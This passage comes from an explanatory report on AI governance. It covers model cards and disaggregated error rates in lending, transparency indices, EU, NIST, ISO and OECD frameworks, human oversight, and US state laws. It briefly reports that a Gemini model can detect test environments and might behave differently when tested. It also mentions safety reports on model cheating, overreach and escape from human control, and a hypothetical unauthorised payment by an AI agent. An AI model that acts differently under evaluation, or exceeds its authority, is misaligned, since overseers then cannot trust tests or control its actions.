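The model would have turned away 18% of the reliable borrowers from abroad, six times the rate for those born in the country. Its overall accuracy of 94.6% doesn't reveal this difference because only one loan in ten went to someone from abroad. The bank would also miss the problem if it counted only the errors that cost it money, which are the defaults the model failed to predict, because the model missed 20% of defaults in both groups.

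Different groups care most about different errors. In surveillance, for example, the people who run the system worry about missing a suspect, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues, who give this example, advise developers to report every type of error and to say which they tried hardest to avoid.

Testing one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem. In the next example, each of the four groups contains 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and the table shows how many of them the model wrongly predicted would default.

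| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) | 5% |
| 40 and over | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 5% |
| All ages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A lending model can have the same false positive rate for men and women, and for younger and older borrowers, yet have a rate for younger women four times that for younger men. Mitchell and colleagues call tests of such combinations "intersectional" and illustrate the need for them with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but overlooked that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

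As with the hiring tool, results for small groups are uncertain, so the researchers also ask for confidence intervals. If 50 borrowers from abroad repaid, a measured rate of 18% could mean a true rate from 10% to 31%. The bank must also know which group each borrower belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone else's impression.

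### Smiling faces and toxic comments

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photos. They tested it on a public collection of celebrity portraits and broke down the results by age and gender. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups, and it missed more of the real smiles of men in general. The researchers concluded that the model would suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo album, but perhaps not a product for a diverse audience. They also warn against using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how the faces looked.

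The portraits had no labels for race or skin type, so the evaluation in the first example card could not test for the kind of error Buolamwini had found. The card listed this gap under its caveats.

The other card covers Perspective API, a Google-owned service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The researchers tested it by putting identity terms such as "gay" into otherwise identical template sentences. They didn't use real comments because those that mention certain groups are more often toxic, which would have made the test unreliable. The first version of the model did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The fifth version, which its developers had trained to reduce the bias, performed much more evenly across the terms.

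Users had complained about the first version before anyone wrote the card. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a routine card at launch could have helped the developers find the bias earlier. This is plausible because filling in the section would have required running the test, but a card written afterwards is not proof of it.

### Toolkits, Hugging Face and system cards

Google published its first model cards for some of its image-recognition products, including face detection, according to VentureBeat. In 2020 it released a free toolkit with a standard template. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* demonstrates the toolkit on a model that predicts income from census data.

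Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, did more to spread the format. It provided instructions and training materials for writing cards, and it displays every model's description file under the label "Model Card", as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains. The label therefore guarantees little about the file's content, which may be a full report or two lines of installation instructions.

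AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer "system cards" for their main models. The name suggests a description of the whole product, including its filters and other safeguards, but people use it loosely. Fortune (2025), for example, treats "system card" and "model card" as two names for the same safety report. Google keeps its cards short and puts the detail in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers safeguards, monitoring after launch, outside testing, cheating and overreach by the model, and the risks that the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control.

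### A Gemini card from 2026

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than 50 cards. One of the more recent, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), describes a general-purpose model that works with text, images, audio and video. The table compares this card with the original nine sections.

| Original section | In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Kept, but the architecture field only points to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card |
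| Intended use | A few words on coding, business and agent tasks; for acceptable use, a pointer to the older card |
| Factors | Missing |
| Metrics | Scores, with the methods on a separate web page |
| Evaluation data | Names of benchmarks, again with details elsewhere |
| Training data | Only a pointer to the older card |
| Quantitative analyses | Results on 18 benchmarks, mostly alongside competing models, but none by group of people |
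| Ethical considerations | Much longer than in the 2018 examples, with safety tests and an assessment of severe risks |
| Caveats and recommendations | A short paragraph on limitations such as invented facts and outdated knowledge |

Gemini's model card keeps most of the headings but omits the disaggregated results. This is partly excusable, because people use Gemini for thousands of different tasks, while a smile detector makes one kind of decision, so its errors are easy to count. Google could still test, for instance, whether the model rates the same CV differently under different names. The card includes a safety test in several languages but gives a single figure for all of them. A bank that wants to use Gemini on loan files would have to test for unequal treatment itself.

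The safety figures are also hard to interpret because they show only the change from the previous model. In the main text test, unsafe answers rose by 1.17 percentage points, but the card does not give the starting rate. A rise from 0.5% to 1.67% would more than triple the rate, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would barely change it. Google says its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

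The assessment of severe risks, which has no equivalent in the 2018 template, is more informative. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks and one of its thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not the capability levels themselves. Google also reports that the model can detect when it is in a test environment. A model that can do this might behave differently during tests.

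### How complete cards are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

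| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly documented how they had trained a model and neglected its limits and test results, which would have taken more work. Even the environmental figure overstates developers' effort, because software generated about 85% of those sections. The evaluation sections tended to report results for a whole test set without breaking them down by group. A keyword search can miss information under an unusual heading, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

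Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Comparing weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, the team found that downloads of these models rose moderately relative to those of 92 similar models that got no new card. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found a similar link among the 15,000 most popular models, but only as a correlation. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may document models more carefully when many people already use them. The experiment is better evidence that cards attract users, although it was small and short. Neither study shows that users read the sections on limitations or chose more suitable models.

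More recent samples appear more complete but still have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards in eleven categories. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% named unsuitable uses, and only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's outputs. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so the difference from 2022 does not prove that cards in general have improved.

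*Learning From the Best*, a study from November 2026, includes a close reading of 18 cards for especially popular models. The typical card in this sample had more than 1,000 words, about twice as many as the typical card for popular models overall. Twelve of the 18 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The other six discussed none of these, although intended use was one of the original nine sections.

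For the large AI companies, the best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much the makers of general-purpose models disclose, in model cards or elsewhere. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. The team asked the companies for reports and collected the information itself for six that did not supply one.

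The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

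Part of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the index rather than from companies disclosing less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators that year, made several stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Google got no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture, or for naming the user data it trains on, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. A little later, Google promised more information, especially on training data, distribution and intended uses, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

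### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A complete card is of limited use if it is published after people have started using the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information on safety testing, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, quotes Google's head of product for Gemini as saying the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". On 9 April, Fortune reported that Google appeared to have broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

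Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) a week later, three weeks after the release. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager", and that Google called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June.

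In an open letter organised by PauseAI in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. They wanted a fixed timetable for future safety reports and, according to Fortune (2025), a clear definition of when a model counts as deployed. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5. Fortune (2025) also reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

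Google has a point about the wording, since the companies had promised to publish reports but apparently not by the day of release. Its explanation that the model was experimental is weaker, because the public could already use it. If a company can postpone a card by calling a release experimental, or skip it by calling a model less advanced than its others, readers won't have the card when they decide whether to rely on the model. Some delay remains. According to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the longer report on severe risks would be published "shortly".

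### Limits and proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of model cards, which is that their usefulness and accuracy depend on the "integrity of the creator(s)". The company that sells the model chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results, so it can mislead without lying by leaving out a group with unfavourable results. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash does show competitors ahead on several benchmarks, but a customer cannot easily tell which results are missing from a card. The researchers therefore recommended combining cards with outside audits, attempts by testers to make the model fail, and feedback from users.

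Other proposals try to make cards more complete. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* recommends software that reminds developers of missing sections while they work and links statements in the card to the code behind them. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes scoring cards automatically. Both ideas would help with forgotten sections. Liang's team needed 40 minutes per card, which suggests that writing one is not much of a burden. But running tests that were never run takes far longer, and a program that checks whether a card has a section on bias will not detect errors in that section.

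Model cards can also be tied to the law. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) suggests separate cards for data and models, with extra fields taken from the draft EU AI Act, such as the member states where the model is on sale. The final Act has its own documentation requirements, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) now covers the training data of the Gemini 3 Pro family in a standard form. Legal requirements are more effective than templates at getting companies to disclose information they would rather withhold.

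Even a better model card would describe only the model, and a good model can still do harm when a customer misapplies it. The card for Perspective API advises against fully automated moderation, but a website can ignore this advice and delete comments without human involvement. System cards cover some of the safeguards around a model, and outsiders can document more. The AI Agent Index entry on Gemini, for example, covers how its web crawlers treat sites that opt out. Neither kind of document can describe how a particular customer uses the product, so the customer has to document that.

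Finally, cards become outdated. The two versions of the toxicity model show how much can change under a single product name, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release. Google does publish cards for new versions, but they often refer to older cards for details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data, so a customer who saves only the latest card will have an incomplete record. The bank should therefore save every card that the latest one refers to, record the exact version of the model it uses, and require the vendor to announce changes before they take effect. The bank can then repeat its own tests by group, since the results on an old card may no longer apply.

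## How the frameworks differ in scope, status and force

The EU AI Act is the only framework in this table that binds companies by itself. The others are voluntary, but laws, supervisors and contracts can give them force.

| Framework | Author | Kind and status | Written for | Governs | Outside check | Access | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD | Principles, not legally binding | Governments and AI actors | AI systems throughout their lifecycle | None for companies | Free | May 2024 |
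| OECD due diligence guidance | OECD | Voluntary guidance | Suppliers, developers and users of AI | The organisation and its business relationships | Complaints to a National Contact Point | Free | First edition, February 2026 |
| NIST AI RMF | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation | The organisation and its systems | None required | Free | Version 1.0, January 2023; revision in progress |
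| EU ethics guidelines and ALTAI | Expert group appointed by the European Commission | Principles and questionnaire, not legally binding | Developers and users of AI | Individual systems | None | Free | April 2019; ALTAI July 2020 |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Law | Mainly providers and deployers | Systems, by their use, and general-purpose models | Authorities; independent assessors for some products | Free | Amended July 2026 |
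| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary standard | Any organisation | The organisation's management system | Optional certification audit | Paid | First edition, December 2023 |
| Google's AI Principles | Google | A company's own principles | Google | Google's research and products | None | Free | February 2025 |
| Model card | Nine researchers, mostly at Google | Documentation format | Developers who release models | One model | None | Free | Proposal of 2018, which companies adapt |

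The frameworks' differences in scope matter when a system changes. If the vendor of a bank's credit-scoring model releases a retrained version, the vendor should write a new model card, because each card describes one version. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank repeats its risk and impact assessments if the change is significant. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the vendor will also have to decide whether the retraining is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. The OECD and NIST call for continuing risk management but do not tie it to a particular release.

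### Human oversight in each framework

The OECD treats human oversight as a value with two practical parts, the capacity for oversight (principle 1.2(b)) and the means to override or shut down a system (principle 1.4(b)). A bank could claim to satisfy both with a loan officer who reviews every refusal, or with one manager who knows how to switch the model off. The EU ethics guidelines make human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements and distinguish several degrees of human involvement, but the company chooses among them. Google's 2025 principles call for "appropriate" human oversight, and Google decides what is appropriate. Its contract with the Pentagon reportedly also uses the word "appropriate" in the sentence on autonomous weapons.

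NIST turns the value into a process. Under Govern 3.2, the organisation has policies that define who does what in overseeing its AI systems. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents the oversight of a particular system in line with those policies. At the bank, the policy could state that loan officers decide on refusals and that only the head of lending may change the model's cut-off score. The Map 3.5 documentation would cover how many refusals each officer handles and whether the officers catch the model's errors.

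No control title in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human oversight, so an organisation normally adopts it as a result of its own risk assessment. The controls on monitoring and event logs can help show that the oversight takes place. An organisation that sees no need for human oversight could in principle leave it out, if it can justify this to the auditor.

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between, for example, the vendor of a loan-scoring system and the bank that uses it. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them authority and support. Effective oversight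 depends on both companies, since loan officers need scores they can interpret and enough time to review them.

The model card has no section on human oversight. At most, the intended-use section includes the developer's advice, such as the warning against fully automated moderation on the Perspective API card.

These differences matter in practice. Suppose again that one loan officer at the bank handles every refusal the model proposes, about 100 a day. The officer is allowed to overrule the model but almost never does.

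| Framework | Would this arrangement pass? |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Arguably, because a person can step in |
| EU ethics guidelines | The bank could truthfully answer "human-in-the-loop", but honest answers about excessive reliance would reveal the problem |
| NIST AI RMF | Govern 3.2 probably, if a policy defines the role; Map 3.5 only if the bank has also assessed whether the reviews work |
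| ISO/IEC 42001 | It depends on the limits the bank set and on whether it acts when it exceeds them |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because the officer lacks the support to do the job |
| A principle like Google's | Yes, if the bank's managers call it appropriate |
| Model card | The card would not cover it |

### How crosswalks work

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework with related provisions of another. It helps a company that already follows one framework find work it can reuse for another. The OECD's due diligence guidance opens each of its six steps with a crosswalk. The first covers 18 frameworks and laws, including South Korea's AI Basic Act and Singapore's testing framework. The table below condenses the entries for three of them.

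| OECD step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management systems | Govern | Clauses 4 to 10; A.2, part of A.5 | Articles 9, 17 |
| 2. Identify and assess harms | Govern 1 and 4, Map 1 to 5 | Clauses 6, 8; A.5 | Articles 9, 55 |
| 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harms | Map 1, Manage 1 to 4 | Clauses 6, 8; A.5, A.7 | Articles 9, 50, 55 |
| 4. Track results | Measure 1 and 4 | Clauses 8 to 10; parts of A.6 and A.8 | Articles 9, 55, 60, 72 |
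| 5. Communicate | Manage 4 | Clause 7; parts of A.6 and A.8 | Articles 13, 53, 55 |
| 6. Remedy | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Suppose the bank compares predicted and actual defaults in a monthly report to satisfy Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001. The fourth row suggests that the bank could use the same report as evidence for NIST's Measure function and the OECD's tracking step.

The OECD's tables leave out too much to be a good guide to what a company must do. They omit Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act, so a bank that relied on the tables would overlook its duties on human oversight and on assessing the impact on fundamental rights. They also omit NIST's Measure 2, which contains the fairness test, and the ISO controls on the use of AI systems.

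NIST publishes its own crosswalks, some more detailed, such as its control-by-control table for the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. An earlier NIST table compares the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI with the European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, not the final text agreed by the Parliament and Council. Anyone who uses a crosswalk should therefore check which versions it compares.

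### Why a match is not equivalence

The OECD warns that its table "is not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may vary. For example, NIST's Govern 3.2 and Article 26 of the AI Act can reasonably be matched, since both concern the people who oversee AI systems. But a bank that adopts a policy naming its loan officers as overseers has done much of what Govern 3.2 describes, and would still fall short of Article 26 if the officers had no training. A bank could also satisfy Article 26 through excellent oversight of its credit model, but fall short of Govern 3.2 because it has no policy for its other AI systems.

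Two provisions can also match the same OECD step without matching each other. The OECD matches its tracking step with both ISO's control on event logs and Article 72 of the AI Act, which covers monitoring after sale. But a vendor with good logs does not necessarily comply with Article 72, which requires the vendor to plan how it will collect and analyse data on the system's performance while customers are using it.

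Vocabulary is part of the difficulty. According to the OECD's glossary, "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" are different names for broadly the same step. It is more dangerous when one word has several meanings, as "risk" does. In the AI Act, "risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST also counts positive consequences, and the OECD includes harm that a company's business partners cause. Under the OECD guidance, a company that buys labelled graphic medical images should therefore examine the distress of the workers who label them as a risk. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the developer of the finished system would look at the dangers of the system itself, and could overlook the labellers without breaching that article.

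The meaning of "incident" also varies. The OECD uses "AI incident" for an event that leads to harm and "AI hazard" for one that plausibly could. NIST and two US security agencies use "control incident" for an event that need not harm anyone. If a bank's AI agent makes an unauthorised payment and staff reverse it before anyone loses money, that is a control incident but probably only a hazard in the OECD's terms. A contract that requires a vendor to report "incidents" should state which meaning it uses.

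### Two common gaps

The OECD found only seven frameworks and laws with provisions related to remedy, its sixth step. None of the three in the table above is among them. It concludes that existing frameworks cover remedy and stakeholder engagement less comprehensively than its own approach does.

This conclusion partly reflects the OECD's method of comparing the other frameworks with its own six steps. The gap is also smaller than the empty row suggests. NIST calls for a way to appeal results, ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on reports from outsiders, and the AI Act lets people complain to an authority. However, these provisions mostly let people be heard, whereas the OECD understands remedy as restoring them, as far as possible, to the situation they would have been in without the harm.

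Suppose the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, who then borrows €10,000 elsewhere for a year at 14% interest instead of the bank's 6%. A successful appeal would correct the decision, but a full remedy would also cover the extra interest, which is €800 if the applicant repays the whole loan at the end of the year. The OECD's other forms of remedy include apologies, medical or psychological care, and changes that prevent the harm from happening again.

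Stakeholder engagement means consulting the people a system affects. The OECD says it should be a two-way exchange in good faith, and that people should be able to comment before the company makes major decisions. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers about new high-risk systems, which is much less than consulting them. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people about each one. Such a company can hold broader consultations and reserve detailed ones for certain high-risk uses.

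### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Lawmakers can give a voluntary framework force by protecting companies that follow it. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a statute in force since 1 January 2026, offers such protection. Among other things, the statute prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Each violation that a company cannot cure carries a fine of $80,000 to $200,000. However, a company is not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk-management framework for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count, although the statute does not name it.

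Law firms describe this defence differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* presents compliance with NIST's framework or a similar standard as sufficient. In Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must also have discovered the violation, a reading much closer to the statute.

The defence has limited value. A company that discovers a violation through testing or feedback from others is protected even if it follows no framework. A company that discriminates by accident should rarely need the defence, because unequal results alone do not prove intent under the statute. Federally insured banks satisfy the ban on discrimination if they comply with banking law.

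Because the defence in Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the conditions for the defence by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas. A company that relies on the defence has to follow NIST's revisions.

Good records may help a company more. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A company with a complete model card and regular monitoring reports would have most of this ready.

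Colorado has abandoned a legal defence for companies that follow a recognised AI framework. An amended version of the state's 2024 AI bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), offered the defence to companies that also took steps to find and correct violations. The act would also have required deployers to use reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed a law to repeal and replace the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

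The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no legal defence for following NIST, ISO or any other framework. Articles that still recommend the NIST framework as a legal defence in Colorado are therefore out of date.

Some of the frameworks' content has nevertheless become law there. The new statute covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, housing and insurance. A vendor must give its customers much of what belongs in a model card, including the intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. It must also tell them about important updates. A lender that refuses a loan must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what role the system played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

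The Colorado General Assembly defined that review more precisely than most frameworks define oversight. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's answer. The officer with 100 refusals a day would struggle to meet this definition. But the review happens only on request after a refusal, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act requires oversight while the system is in use.

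The Colorado law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on 20 November. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, notes that the state's draft rules also keep it. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and gives companies nothing definite to plan around.

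Colorado's new approach is probably better for applicants. A defence encourages companies to adopt a framework, but NIST's documents contain no thresholds, so a court would struggle to decide whether a company had "substantially" complied. It could much more easily establish whether a reviewer had training and looked at the evidence.

### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors can influence companies without issuing binding rules. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, divided its November 2026 framework for bank examiners into 16 components, including permitted use, human oversight, vendor risk and internal audit. The framework supports examiners' judgement and is not a list of duties for banks, but a bank that expects an examination has good reason to prepare for questions about each component.

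The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Examiners may also consider the degree of human oversight when judging a system's risk. In the EU, by contrast, a system that scores loan applicants is high-risk regardless of how many officers check its results.

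The OCC's executive summary mentions neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001, so a bank cannot assume that a certificate will satisfy an examiner. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank that has built its AI programme around NIST's four functions will therefore need to show how the programme connects with its existing management of credit, operational and compliance risk.

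### Contracts, investors and the White House accord

Business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they choose suppliers, according to the OECD. A contract can turn a voluntary framework into an obligation for the vendor, but how much the vendor must do depends on the wording. A promise only to "follow the NIST AI RMF" commits the vendor to very little. A bank buying an AI product can easily check whether the vendor has kept a promise to send it error rates by age and sex within ten working days of each new version. A promise to maintain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also easy to check, provided the contract states that the certificate must cover that product.

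The new Colorado law voids any contract clause that makes one party bear the other's liability for discrimination resulting from the other's own conduct. A lender could not, for example, make its vendor pay for discrimination caused by the lender's own misuse of the model. Either company may still buy insurance.

Investors can also press companies to adopt rules. The OECD describes a campaign that began in 2022, in which investors approached 44 of the 150 companies in a digital inclusion benchmark, focusing on those without public AI principles. The campaign helped persuade 14 more companies to publish principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 (31%). This is a modest achievement, since publishing principles takes a company little effort.

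Another reference document may appear in January 2027, when minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. If the standards are specific enough to test, customers could write them into contracts with companies that never signed the accord.

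## Whether frameworks change what organisations do

A framework reduces harm only if an organisation adopts it, adoption changes how people work, and the new way of working prevents harm. A bank, for example, can adopt a framework by passing a board resolution. Its work changes if loan officers start correcting the credit model's mistakes, and harm falls if the bank then refuses fewer reliable borrowers. Surveys give a rough idea of adoption. The evidence on practice comes mostly from interviews, and the evidence on harm comes almost entirely from studies of older quality and environmental standards.

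### Surveys of adoption

The headline results of the main 2025 and 2026 surveys concern AI governance in general, not the uptake of particular frameworks. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, rising to over 85% among those that used AI. The IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. "Working on" is a broad category that could include a company that has only begun to draft a policy.

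ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields in 2026, and 90% believed that employees in their organisation used AI, according to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Only 38% reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 25% had no active policy, according to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026). The share with a formal policy is probably the most useful of the survey figures, because most respondents should know whether one exists.

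Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 professionals in the United States who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents believed they could pass an audit today and 27% described their governance programme as fully mature. Schellman announced that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit but "only 27% actually are", although both figures are self-reported and nobody audited the enterprises. The figures don't contradict each other, since a company can pass an audit with a programme that still needs work. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

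Compliance Week ran its *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026) with the software vendor konaAI, covering 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a "strong governance framework".

The results range from 25% to 77% largely because the questions differ. All four surveys probably overstate adoption, because people who work in governance or compliance are more likely to work for employers that take AI governance seriously. The surveys also counted people rather than organisations, so a large company may appear several times. Uptake figures given without a named survey deserve even less weight.

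### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, changes decisions. The ACM has had a code since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, most of them over 40. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and were given a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short dilemmas, mostly adapted from real questions on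 an online forum for programmers. One dilemma was whether to copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

None of the 11 dilemmas produced a statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

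The experiment can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second action, compared with 46% of the others. Among students the shares were 52% and 35%. With 11 dilemmas, one such gap could easily be due to chance, but samples of this size would often miss a real difference of 13 points. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that they measured what people said they would do. The control group had read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code's text adds to a general reminder.

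Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. Following a governance framework also involves more than reading it. A bank that follows NIST's framework assigns people to tasks and keeps records, which might change behaviour even if nobody finds the text persuasive. A company that only circulates its AI principles by email should expect little change in behaviour.

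The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had all been unwilling to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the study did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

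### Governance teams at work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that over six years, awareness of responsible AI grew, the work became more routine, and companies adopted more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not fit their product or industry. For example, a credit analyst may receive a general fairness checklist that doesn't mention loan defaults.

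The review also shows that little of this research can establish cause and effect. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia. Interviews can help explain why a policy fails, but people who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but have limited independence from it.

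*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is a field study of less interested staff at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to use responsible-AI ("RAI") processes. The researchers sat in on meetings, talked with developers, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They had planned to introduce better templates, checklists and audits, but found a more serious problem. Practitioners felt the processes had little to do with them and resisted using them. The researchers warn against generalising from a single organisation, but the same problem could arise at a bank, where an analyst who regards a spreadsheet formula as "not really AI" would leave it out of the inventory, however good the form is.

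People may also do the new work without changing any decisions. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, distinguish between governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. At the bank, a monthly report on how often officers overrule the model is an activity. It has value if it reaches someone who can change the model or the officers' workload, and it reduces risk if the resulting changes lead to fewer wrong decisions.

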